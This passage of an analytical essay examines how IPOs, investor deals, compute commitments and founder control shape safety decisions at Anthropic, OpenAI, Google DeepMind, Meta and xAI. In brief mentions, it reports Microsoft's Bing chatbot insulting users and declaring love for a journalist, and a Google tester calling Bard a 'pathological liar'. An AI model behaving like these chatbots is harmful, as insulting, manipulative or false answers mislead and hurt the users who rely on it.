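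No attorney general has a role like the one that California's and Delaware's have at OpenAI, because no charity has ever controlled Anthropic.

### What investors learned about the cost of safety

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and tells investors that safety work can reduce its revenue. Before each release, a team of specialists studies whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Depending on the results, Anthropic may delay the model, limit who can use it or keep it from general use.

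Anthropic does not promise to do any of these things or say how much revenue it is willing to lose. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thinks Anthropic is trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In September Amodei had called on AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus made clear that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did.

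The filing also describes a strategy that depends on speed. Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones (recursive self-improvement) and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Investors therefore read both that Anthropic might hold back a dangerous model and that its business depends on a technique many safety researchers consider especially dangerous.

A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company will do. The company has reason to play down future sacrifices in order to sell shares, but also to mention every possible sacrifice in order to avoid lawsuits from disappointed investors. The warning that Anthropic might delay a model for safety still has some practical value, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it hard to argue in court that a delay surprised them.

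### A record listing in a falling market

On November 18 Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share for 980 million Class A shares. That came to $81.3bn, of which about $2bn went to existing shareholders who were selling. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compared it with $75bn for SpaceX in June. (The figure of $85bn for SpaceX probably includes extra shares sold to meet demand.)

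Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26bn of non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Anthropic expected to keep about $117bn after fees, including proceeds from extra shares that the underwriting banks could buy.

It was a poor time to sell shares in an AI company. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite had dropped 5.5% on November 5 alone because investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares ended their first day at just over $97, even though the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. The shares fell about 8%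 the next day, to $88.91.

Bernstein's estimate of how much listing harms a company's inventions comes from companies whose decision to list depended on the stock market. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in a falling market, so the estimate may not apply to it.

The founders' votes prevent shareholders from replacing management, but the share price still matters. Managers in Stein's model neglect the future when they expect to part with shares at today's price. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and a higher price would make those gifts worth more. Employees who plan to sell shares have a more direct interest in the price. Anthropic itself may also need to sell more shares, because the money it has raised covers only part of the roughly $900bn it has agreed to spend, mostly on computing power and infrastructure.

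### Dropping the promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do, even if its rivals carried on. Keeping this promise could have cost it money. In February 2026, before its listing, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

The argument for dropping them is that if Anthropic stopped alone, its customers could move to developers it considers less careful, and the danger might hardly fall. In Gan's model, too, a single developer that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers. The current policy allows Anthropic to consider other companies' models when it judges its own risks, but the board and the trust must approve any report that relies heavily on this consideration.

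However, the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. In a close race, at least one rival has nearly always not stopped, so a developer that will pause only if the others do may never have to. A promise also matters most when it is hard to keep, and a developer that drops it in advance avoids the embarrassment of breaking it later.

The change is weak evidence of investors' influence, because Anthropic was still private and competition alone could explain the decision. The founders didn't yet have their extra votes, so they couldn't have used them to overrule anyone. The trust gained its separate right to elect four directors that same month, according to Zinner, but that right did not keep the old promise in place, whatever the trustees thought of the new policy.

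### The six-week delay

On November 30, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend, and to make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model.

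Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. In October, however, the evaluation group METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence about the risks of misaligned models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic announced other measures at the same time. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

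In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley argued that the staff transfers and other measures made the pause more than a delay. The transfers may well set Anthropic back more than the six-week wait, because experienced researchers are hard to replace and Amodei said the first group had moved indefinitely.

Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3bn a week. As a rough estimate, if the new model would have increased sales by a fifth, getting it six weeks later because of the training delay would cost about $1.6bn in revenue, and less in profit. The cost would be higher if the delay held up the growth of the whole company. Revenue had grown by 45% in a quarter. At that rate, a company six weeks behind schedule would have about 16% less revenue than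 one on schedule, or $2.7bn a quarter at the third quarter's level of sales.

Computing power is another cost, because Anthropic must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. About $70.7bn of its commitments fell due in the 12 months after September, or roughly $8bn every six weeks. Only part of this would be wasted, though, since Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers, and smaller-scale research continued.

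The pause in general releases could be more expensive, because it has no fixed end date and holds back models that Anthropic might otherwise have been ready to sell. But the company can keep selling the models it has already released, so the cost depends on how soon rivals offer something better.

Anthropic could afford all of this. It had about $131bn on hand according to its October prospectus, and the listing and private sale added about $117bn. Sharma suggests that finance directors test whether their company could survive a 90-day delay. Anthropic would owe about $17bn over 90 days under its commitments at the first year's rate, and even with no revenue it could pay that with about 7% of those funds.

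### What the delay achieved

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5–7% of its length. Amodei, however, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Both can be right because they measure different things. Six weeks could use up much of Anthropic's lead over a rival, or put Anthropic further behind. But the rival and many of Anthropic's researchers keep working, so the world gains much less time than Anthropic loses.

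The forecast does not measure the possible benefits of Anthropic's security and alignment work, which do not depend on postponing dangerous capabilities. Better security could prevent the theft of a model whenever someone builds it, and alignment work could make that model less likely to cause harm. The two-to-three-day figure is a good reason to doubt that the delay slowed the field, but because the size of these other benefits is unknown, it is a poor measure of whether the delay was worthwhile.

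### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. Some investors may have concluded that better safety made the company more valuable. A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from a disaster, and many of its customers would leave if someone stole or misused its models.

The 7% rise, roughly $100bn at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, is hard to interpret because of its size. The revenue lost in the simpler calculation above is about 0.1% of the company's value, far too little to detect among normal daily price changes. Anthropic's shares had gained 17% on their first day and lost about 8% on their second, and no safety announcement accounted for either move.

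Over the preceding weekend, Nolan reported, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors who believed them may have bought shares on November 30 because they thought the company's models were unexpectedly powerful. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei's essay also called for strict regulation of AI, which could help an established developer by making it harder for others to catch up.

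The slump in AI shares also complicates the comparison. A rise during a slump could mean that investors really liked the announcement, or it could be the kind of one-day rebound that often occurs during a longer fall. Separating the two would require subtracting that morning's movement in similar AI shares from Anthropic's, but Nolan's 7% is the raw figure at the opening. The reaction does show that investors did not punish Anthropic severely at first, so it is little evidence of how the founders would respond if they did.

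### Protection, money or judgment

The structure left Anthropic's managers free to delay the release. No shareholder could have removed Amodei for it, and the company did not need to raise money that month. A developer with little cash and debt due might not have been able to do the same. Sharma argues that authority to stop a release means little unless the company can also afford the delay.

But it is hard to know whether Anthropic needed that protection. The shares rose, the immediate cost was small, and the trust did not have to intervene. OpenAI had cancelled a model two months earlier under quite different rules. The delay came 11 days after the shares began trading, before Anthropic had reported quarterly earnings as a listed company. Funding seems to have mattered more than voting control, since Anthropic needed a way to pay its bills but faced no shareholder revolt. A harder test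 would be a delay of several months after a missed revenue target, when rivals were winning customers and Anthropic needed to sell more shares.

Protected founders may also make bad decisions. On November 18, the day before trading began, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

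The number of signatures shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the signers may not share the same reasons. Some were safety researchers, while others were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Anthropic's prospectus gives the charge some support if Mowshowitz is right that AI self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on the practice. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a former employee who had resigned over safety.

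Amodei's essay answered part of the criticism. He called for legal limits on recursive self-improvement, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is less than a quarter as long. But he did not agree that Anthropic should stop. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

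That belief matters a great deal under Anthropic's structure. The same small group of leaders dropped the promise to pause in February and delayed a model in November, and shareholders now have even less power to reverse either kind of decision. The trust can replace most of the directors if it thinks the founders have misjudged the danger. But it would have to recognise the mistake without much expertise of its own, and then persuade enough employees not to help the founders overrule it.

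## Microsoft, Amazon and Google as investors and suppliers of computing

Anthropic's biggest expense is computing power, much of which it buys from companies that own part of Anthropic. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. All three have invested billions of dollars in frontier developers, which have promised to spend far more than that on the hyperscalers' computers.

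Suppose a hyperscaler buys $10bn of new shares in a developer, which spends the money renting the hyperscaler's machines. The $10bn comes back as revenue. If the computing costs $7bn to provide, the hyperscaler has in effect paid $7bn for shares worth $10bn. The developer gets scarce chips without finding another source of cash. But the hyperscaler's sales become a less reliable measure of demand, because it has paid for some of them itself.

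The developers have since promised to spend more on computing from these companies than the companies have invested in them. Microsoft had put more than $13bn into OpenAI since 2019, Quartz (2026) reported, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250bn of computing from Microsoft. Most of the $250bn has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

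Microsoft (2025) reported that it held about 27% of OpenAI after the company restructured, a stake worth roughly $135bn. Four months later, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $110bn in OpenAI at a valuation of $730bn before the new money, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Unless Microsoft also bought shares, the deal would cut its stake to about 23%.

Microsoft also has a licence to use OpenAI's models and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. For years, an "AGI clause" meant Microsoft could lose both once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The October 2025 agreement extended the licence to 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then, and required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that it had. The revenue share would still have ended once the panel confirmed AGI.

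In principle, the original clause could have kept OpenAI's most powerful models away from its largest commercial partner. But it gave OpenAI a financial reason to say it had reached AGI, and Microsoft a reason to disagree. The clause didn't require anyone to show the technology was safe.

Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Willison (2026) compared the companies' statements and notes that they had called the AGI process unchanged as late as February. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay the revenue share through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever its technology achieved. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) explains that, in return, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI gained more freedom to work with other cloud companies.

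The new dates could make Microsoft less patient. A model that went on sale in January 2030 would have three years left under the licence, and a one-year safety delay would leave it with two. If sales slipped from 2030 to 2031, Microsoft would lose its share of that revenue, unless OpenAI had already reached the cap on payments. Drug patents have the same effect because their terms run during clinical trials. Microsoft's shares don't expire, so it would still benefit as a shareholder if a delay made OpenAI more valuable in the long run.

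### Google's and Amazon's terms with Anthropic

Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and has no voting rights, according to a New York Times report on court filings that Siegler quotes. The prospectus limits Google to 14.99% and Amazon to 12%, but each can waive its own limit, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

Both companies supply money in stages. Google bought about $10bn of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement, and Anthropic can ask for up to $20bn more by the end of 2030, though that limit falls by as much as $10bn if Google buys shares alongside the listing. Access to this additional money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can defer the payments that have revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded those targets in the past. It had not drawn any of the additional money by June 30.

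Amazon is Anthropic's shareholder, lender, supplier and customer. It bought about $5bn of Anthropic shares under an April agreement and offered up to $15bn more, in $5bn portions that become available as the two companies meet targets for computing capacity. It also holds $6.2bn of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it couldn't convert into shares without its stake exceeding 12%. When those loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

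| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025 | About 14% | Up to 12% |
| Votes | Can help remove directors but not appoint them | No general vote | No general vote |
| Promised computing purchases | $250bn | At least $121.3bn by 2033 | At least $110bn by 2036 |
| Further funding on offer | None announced | Up to $20bn | Up to $15bn |
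| Main conditions | – | Revenue and computing contracts | Computing capacity |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the public copies of these contracts black out the revenue targets and the units of capacity. The visible conditions reward growth. If a safety delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target, Google could hold back money. This would hardly matter to Anthropic today because it has so much cash, but it could matter a great deal to a developer that had used up its reserves.

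### Influence without votes

A hyperscaler can also affect a developer through the supply of chips. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Late delivery can slow a developer down regardless of who elects its board. Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX's AI business, a rival developer, and will pay about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is running. From early 2027, either side can end those contracts with 90 days' notice.

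Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0bn, but it went from an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter to a loss of $567m. The company attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0bn charge for matching donations and $5.0bn of computing under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Such computing costs "significantly more" than the same capacity under contracts lasting several years. Part of the higher price buys the freedom to pause, because a developer with short contracts can slow down without paying for idle machines.

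Microsoft's control over distribution caused a dispute with OpenAI. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's head of revenue, wrote in an internal memo that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over OpenAI's cloud deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50bn in OpenAI. Microsoft took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and the two companies agreed on looser terms in April. The dispute was about sales, but a partner with such a contract could also object to a delay that reduced its sales.

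Developers can reduce their dependence on the hyperscalers by owning more of their equipment. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. Doing so would give the hyperscalers less influence over Anthropic, but it would also increase Anthropic's fixed costs.

### What a delay costs a supplier

A supplier can profit from selling computing even if the developer's shares never rise, as Weiss's objection to profit caps implies. If its profit margin were 20%, Google would make about $24bn from Anthropic's minimum purchases, more than twice what it paid for shares under the March agreement.

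This doesn't necessarily make a supplier more impatient. Suppose a delay costs a developer $20bn in sales and reduces its need for computing by $10bn. The supplier has already built the machines and can't rent them to anyone else. If the contract charges for use, the developer saves the $10bn and the supplier loses it, but if the contract has a guaranteed minimum payment, the developer pays the $10bn anyway.

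| Who loses | Pays only for use | Pays a guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $10bn | $20bn |
| Financial investor with 14% | $1.4bn | $2.8bn |
| Supplier with 14% | $11.4bn | $2.8bn |

The guaranteed minimum purchase protects the supplier from the delay and doubles the cost to the developer's other owners. Anthropic has guaranteed minimum purchases to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the pressure against delay is more likely to come from its own finances than from its suppliers. A supplier would still lose sales above the minimum, and perhaps the next contract.

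Amazon and Microsoft also each supply computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic and have agreed to invest in both. Fortune (2026) puts Microsoft's commitment to Anthropic at $5bn. If Anthropic holds back a model and its customers switch to OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft may sell nearly as much computing as before. A rule that slowed every developer would cost them much more. They therefore have reason to tolerate a delay by one company but to resist a common limit, which reduces the risk far more in Gan's model.

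### Computing bills as a kind of debt

Like loan repayments, compute commitments fall due whether or not business is good.

Suppose two developers each earn $60bn a year. One owes $50bn a year for computing and the other owes $20bn. Each also spends $10bn a year on staff and everything else, so the first breaks even and the second has $30bn left over. If a safety delay costs each of them $12bn in sales, the first is $12bn short and the second still has $18bn. The first can't cut its computing bill, so its managers will look for savings in the part of the budget that includes safety staff.

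Anthropic looks more like the first developer. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $68bn, less than the $70.7bn of commitments due in the 12 months after September. If a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of those sales, it would be about $16bn short before paying its staff. Its cash reserves could cover the gap, but without them it would need to keep growing to pay its suppliers.

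Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. According to the prospectus, Anthropic "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile for growth, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A budget planned this way can also absorb a safety delay, as long as demand isn't weak at the same time.

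Compute commitments are less dangerous than bank loans in some ways. The developer gets computing power for its money, and during a delay it can run safety experiments on machines it has already paid for. A supplier that owns 14% of the developer would also lose money by driving it into bankruptcy, so it may agree to change the terms. Injuries rose at factories when their owners took on more debt, but nobody has measured whether compute commitments have a similar effect on AI safety.

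### How firm the commitments are

The headline totals of computing contracts are a poor guide to what a developer would owe if it slowed down. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) sorts OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts by how easily the companies could cancel them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | $730.4bn | $671.5bn |
| Known to be non-cancellable | None | $441.7bn |
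| Partly cancellable | $42.4bn | $218bn |
| Terms undisclosed or unclear | $688bn | About $12bn |

OpenAI's total is mainly $300bn with Oracle, $250bn with Microsoft and $138bn with Amazon. Its obligations may be as firm as Anthropic's, but it hasn't published a prospectus, and its suppliers haven't disclosed the terms. Anthropic's wider total of $900.9bn includes leases that haven't started. About half of that total falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

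Anthropic can leave its "non-cancellable" agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, and it can cancel capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Other contracts commit Anthropic to much less than their face value. The SpaceX deals could cost up to $120.5bn, but if Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay no more than about $22bn from December 2026 onwards.

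OpenAI has less revenue to cover its spending commitments. It expected about $36bn in 2026, only slightly more than Anthropic earned in the first nine months. In a presentation prepared in July, OpenAI projected spending of about $856bn on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030. It had given investors a target of roughly $600bn in February, although the two figures may not cover the same things. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, adds that OpenAI expected to spend $278bn more cash than it generated between 2026 and 2030. Its partners would finance much of the construction.

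### Borrowing and the autumn fall in AI shares

Those partners also have to raise money. Oracle sold $18bn of bonds in September 2025, soon after signing its contract with OpenAI. In November 2026, after raising another $20bn, it insisted that it had fully funded the contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle would still have to pay its bondholders if OpenAI paid late, so the bondholders depend on OpenAI's sales without owning OpenAI shares.

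Anthropic has an unusual loan from Broadcom, which leases it chips. Anthropic can pay up to $42bn of the rent with notes at 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. Each $1bn paid this way would grow to $1.56bn after five years. During a breach, the rate on new notes is 13%.

The autumn fall in AI shares left the Nasdaq Composite about 12% below its October record on November 5, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors doubted AI spending would pay off and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. On December 4, the index was still slightly below its level of a month earlier, according to Xinhua.

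More expensive capital raises the discount rate. For the trillion-dollar company considered earlier, a rise from 10% to 15% would cut the value of the $1bn safety measure from $2.48bn to $1.99bn, so the company should still buy it. A shortage of cash is a bigger threat, because existing computing bills don't shrink when share prices fall.

OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic. If it raised the whole $278bn at once by selling new shares at its $852bn valuation, the buyers would own about 25% of the company. At half that valuation, they would own about 39%. A 26% stake like the one the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025 would shrink to about 20% in the first case and 16% in the second. Either reduction would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

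Higher financing costs could make AI safer over several years by slowing the growth of computing power. Some of Anthropic's data centre leases depend on the landlord finding finance, so those data centres may never open if lenders pull back. However, developers may cut safety spending before they cut computing, because they can stop hiring safety researchers within weeks but may have to keep paying for computers until the 2030s.

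### What rich backers can do for safety

Wealthy investors can also protect a developer from this kind of shortage. Mowshowitz's figures suggest that Anthropic had used only about $10bn of the $141bn it had raised by the time it filed its prospectus. Part of that money came from Google and Amazon, which didn't need to sell their stakes quickly. Roche's money similarly helped Genentech test more drugs than it could have afforded alone. A developer with such reserves can afford to lose some sales, even though its largest bills come from suppliers that also invested in it.

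Hyperscalers also have their own reputations to protect. Microsoft sells products based on OpenAI's models to businesses that also buy its other software, so a serious failure could lose it customers far beyond AI. This gives it a reason to insist on tests for errors, data leaks and other faults that customers notice. It has less reason to insist on protection for outsiders, because limited liability normally keeps victims from claiming an investor's assets unless a court also holds the investor responsible as a seller or supplier.

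### When a backer affected a release

Microsoft's test of a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 is the clearest public example of a backer moving faster than its developer. The version used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft tested it without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. The New York Times reported this in 2024, based on a former OpenAI employee's account, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it.

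Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot more widely in February 2023. The chatbot soon insulted users and declared its love for a journalist, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the release without more training.

In both cases Microsoft was deciding when to release its own product, so it didn't need to pressure OpenAI's board. A licence can therefore weaken a developer's safety controls in a way a shareholding does not. OpenAI's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but Microsoft also has the right to use OpenAI's technology. Under the 2025 agreement, that right extended for a time to models meant only for internal use. Microsoft didn't say whether this access continues when it announced the 2026 terms.

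No comparable episode is publicly known at Anthropic. Google and Amazon were among its largest shareholders when it delayed its next model in November, and neither publicly objected. That is weak evidence of patience, because the six-week delay cost them little and Anthropic still owed them their minimum payments.

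## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence: control by founders

Google also builds its own frontier models and needs no outside backer to pay for them. Its parent company, Alphabet, funds Google DeepMind largely from advertising, and Google's two founders hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Founders also control Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set it up to keep commercial pressure away from its research. If impatient shareholders were the main obstacle to safety spending, we would expect these four developers to be among the most careful.

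### DeepMind asks for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for between $400m and $650m, and agreed to set up an ethics board. For years afterwards, as Smith wrote in the technology publication Sifted, DeepMind ran largely independently, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to do open-ended research, including on safety. It could also afford heavy losses. In 2019 it lost £477m, and another Google company wrote off about £1.1bn that DeepMind owed.

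Genentech had a similar arrangement with Roche, but it also had outside shareholders, independent directors and a contract that limited what Roche could do. Google owned all of DeepMind. DeepMind's managers negotiated for more independence, and *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes two of their proposals, a partial spin-off and a legal form that nonprofits use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

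DeepMind therefore remained part of a rich company and gained no right to refuse its instructions. Time magazine reported in 2024 that DeepMind's founders had also obtained a promise in 2014 that their technology would not be used for military or surveillance purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis, who still ran the laboratory, co-wrote the announcement.

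### The same owners before and after ChatGPT

Alphabet has three classes of shares, carrying ten votes, one vote or no vote per share. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the ten-vote shares. They gave up their management jobs in 2019, but nobody can outvote them if they vote together. Alphabet made about $100bn in profit in 2024, and advertising brought in roughly three-quarters of its revenue that year. A safety programme costing $1bn a year would have used about 1% of that profit.

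Google was cautious with chatbots at first, and had held its own, LaMDA, back from general release before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CNBC reported that in December Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers could damage the reputation of a company of Google's size more than a start-up's. Shavell's analysis of liability would predict more caution from a company with more to lose.

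Three months later Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested it beforehand had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had passed the assessment to senior managers, who decided to launch Bard as a limited experiment with warnings.

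Page and Brin had the same voting power in March 2023 as a year earlier, and advertising was still highly profitable. The main change was that Google had a rival with a popular product. Because ownership stayed the same, this is a better test than comparing Google with a developer that has different owners, though it covers only one decision at one company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also became less patient when a competitor took customers from Novo Nordisk.

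In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?* argues that the merger compromised the laboratory's independence and reduced competition for researchers. The merger also brought DeepMind's safety researchers closer to the people building Google's main models. That could give the safety researchers more influence over those models, or it could shift more of their work toward the next release.

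The evidence since then is mixed. In August 2024, the leaders of Google DeepMind's main team for extreme risks wrote that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, although these percentages don't show how many people it had. The laboratory has also published a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities and revised it more than once.

Google DeepMind has become slower to share research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Former staff said it had blocked one paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that it doesn't block papers on security flaws. Counting Google DeepMind's publications would therefore understate its safety research by an unknown amount.

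Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing, and Google said it had kept the commitment. Outsiders couldn't examine the test results before people began using the model, though the delay doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

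By then, Brin had returned to work on Gemini. The New York Times reported that in February 2025 he told the team that the final race to artificial general intelligence was under way, and recommended working 60 hours a week. According to The Verge, he also complained that Google's products had too many filters. Outside shareholders could not have forced him to take these positions.

### Meta and the project investors disliked

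Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. This control gives him some protection from stock market pressure.

In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds. That October Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published an open letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by at least a fifth and limit spending on virtual worlds to $5bn a year. Over the next five months Meta announced 21,000 job cuts, but its virtual-reality division lost $13.7bn in 2022, $16.1bn in 2023 and $17.7bn in 2024.

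Altimeter could not remove Zuckerberg, yet he did much of what it asked. He may have agreed that Meta employed too many people. He also had reason to care about the share price, since Meta pays many employees partly in shares and a low price makes it harder to keep them. But he continued with the project that mattered most to him, at a cost of more than $47bn in three years. The voting control that let him do this would also have let him spend that much on AI safety.

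Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI research in 2025 after a disappointing response to its Llama 4 models. Meta paid $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the group, including some at FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, while still hiring for the team that builds its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

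This resembles DuPont's treatment of its central laboratory, but no activist fund could have threatened Zuckerberg's control. A founder can therefore cut open-ended research for competitive reasons alone. The hedge fund studies are still good evidence that shareholder pressure reduces such research, but they don't imply that the research is secure when that pressure is absent.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that would enable a catastrophe nobody could otherwise cause. Senior people at Meta would make these judgements, and no outside body like OpenAI's foundation could overrule them.

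The policy mattered more at Meta than at most rivals because Meta had let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, and a developer can't recall weights once other people have copied them. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly. Keeping the weights private would also stop rivals from using Meta's work for free, so it would not by itself show that he was putting safety first.

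### xAI becomes part of SpaceX

Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April, xAI became a benefit corporation, similar to a PBC, with a stated purpose of making a positive impact on society and the environment. It dropped that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still described itself as a benefit corporation a year later, in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

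The change ended xAI's duty to report annually on its public benefit. It probably had little effect on xAI's safety decisions, because such duties leave directors so much discretion, but it is evidence that xAI placed little value on the commitment.

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company on February 2, 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*. SpaceX went public in June. Before the listing, Musk held 12.3% of the shares with one vote each and 93.6% of those with ten, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Those figures imply that he held about half of all shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) had put his stake at 42% a month earlier.

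Selling $75bn of new one-vote shares at a valuation of $1.75 trillion would lower Musk's share of the votes only from 85% to about 84%. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its revised prospectus, holders of the ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk could still choose most of the directors if later sales took him below half of the combined vote. The charter also lets him run businesses that compete with SpaceX, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026).

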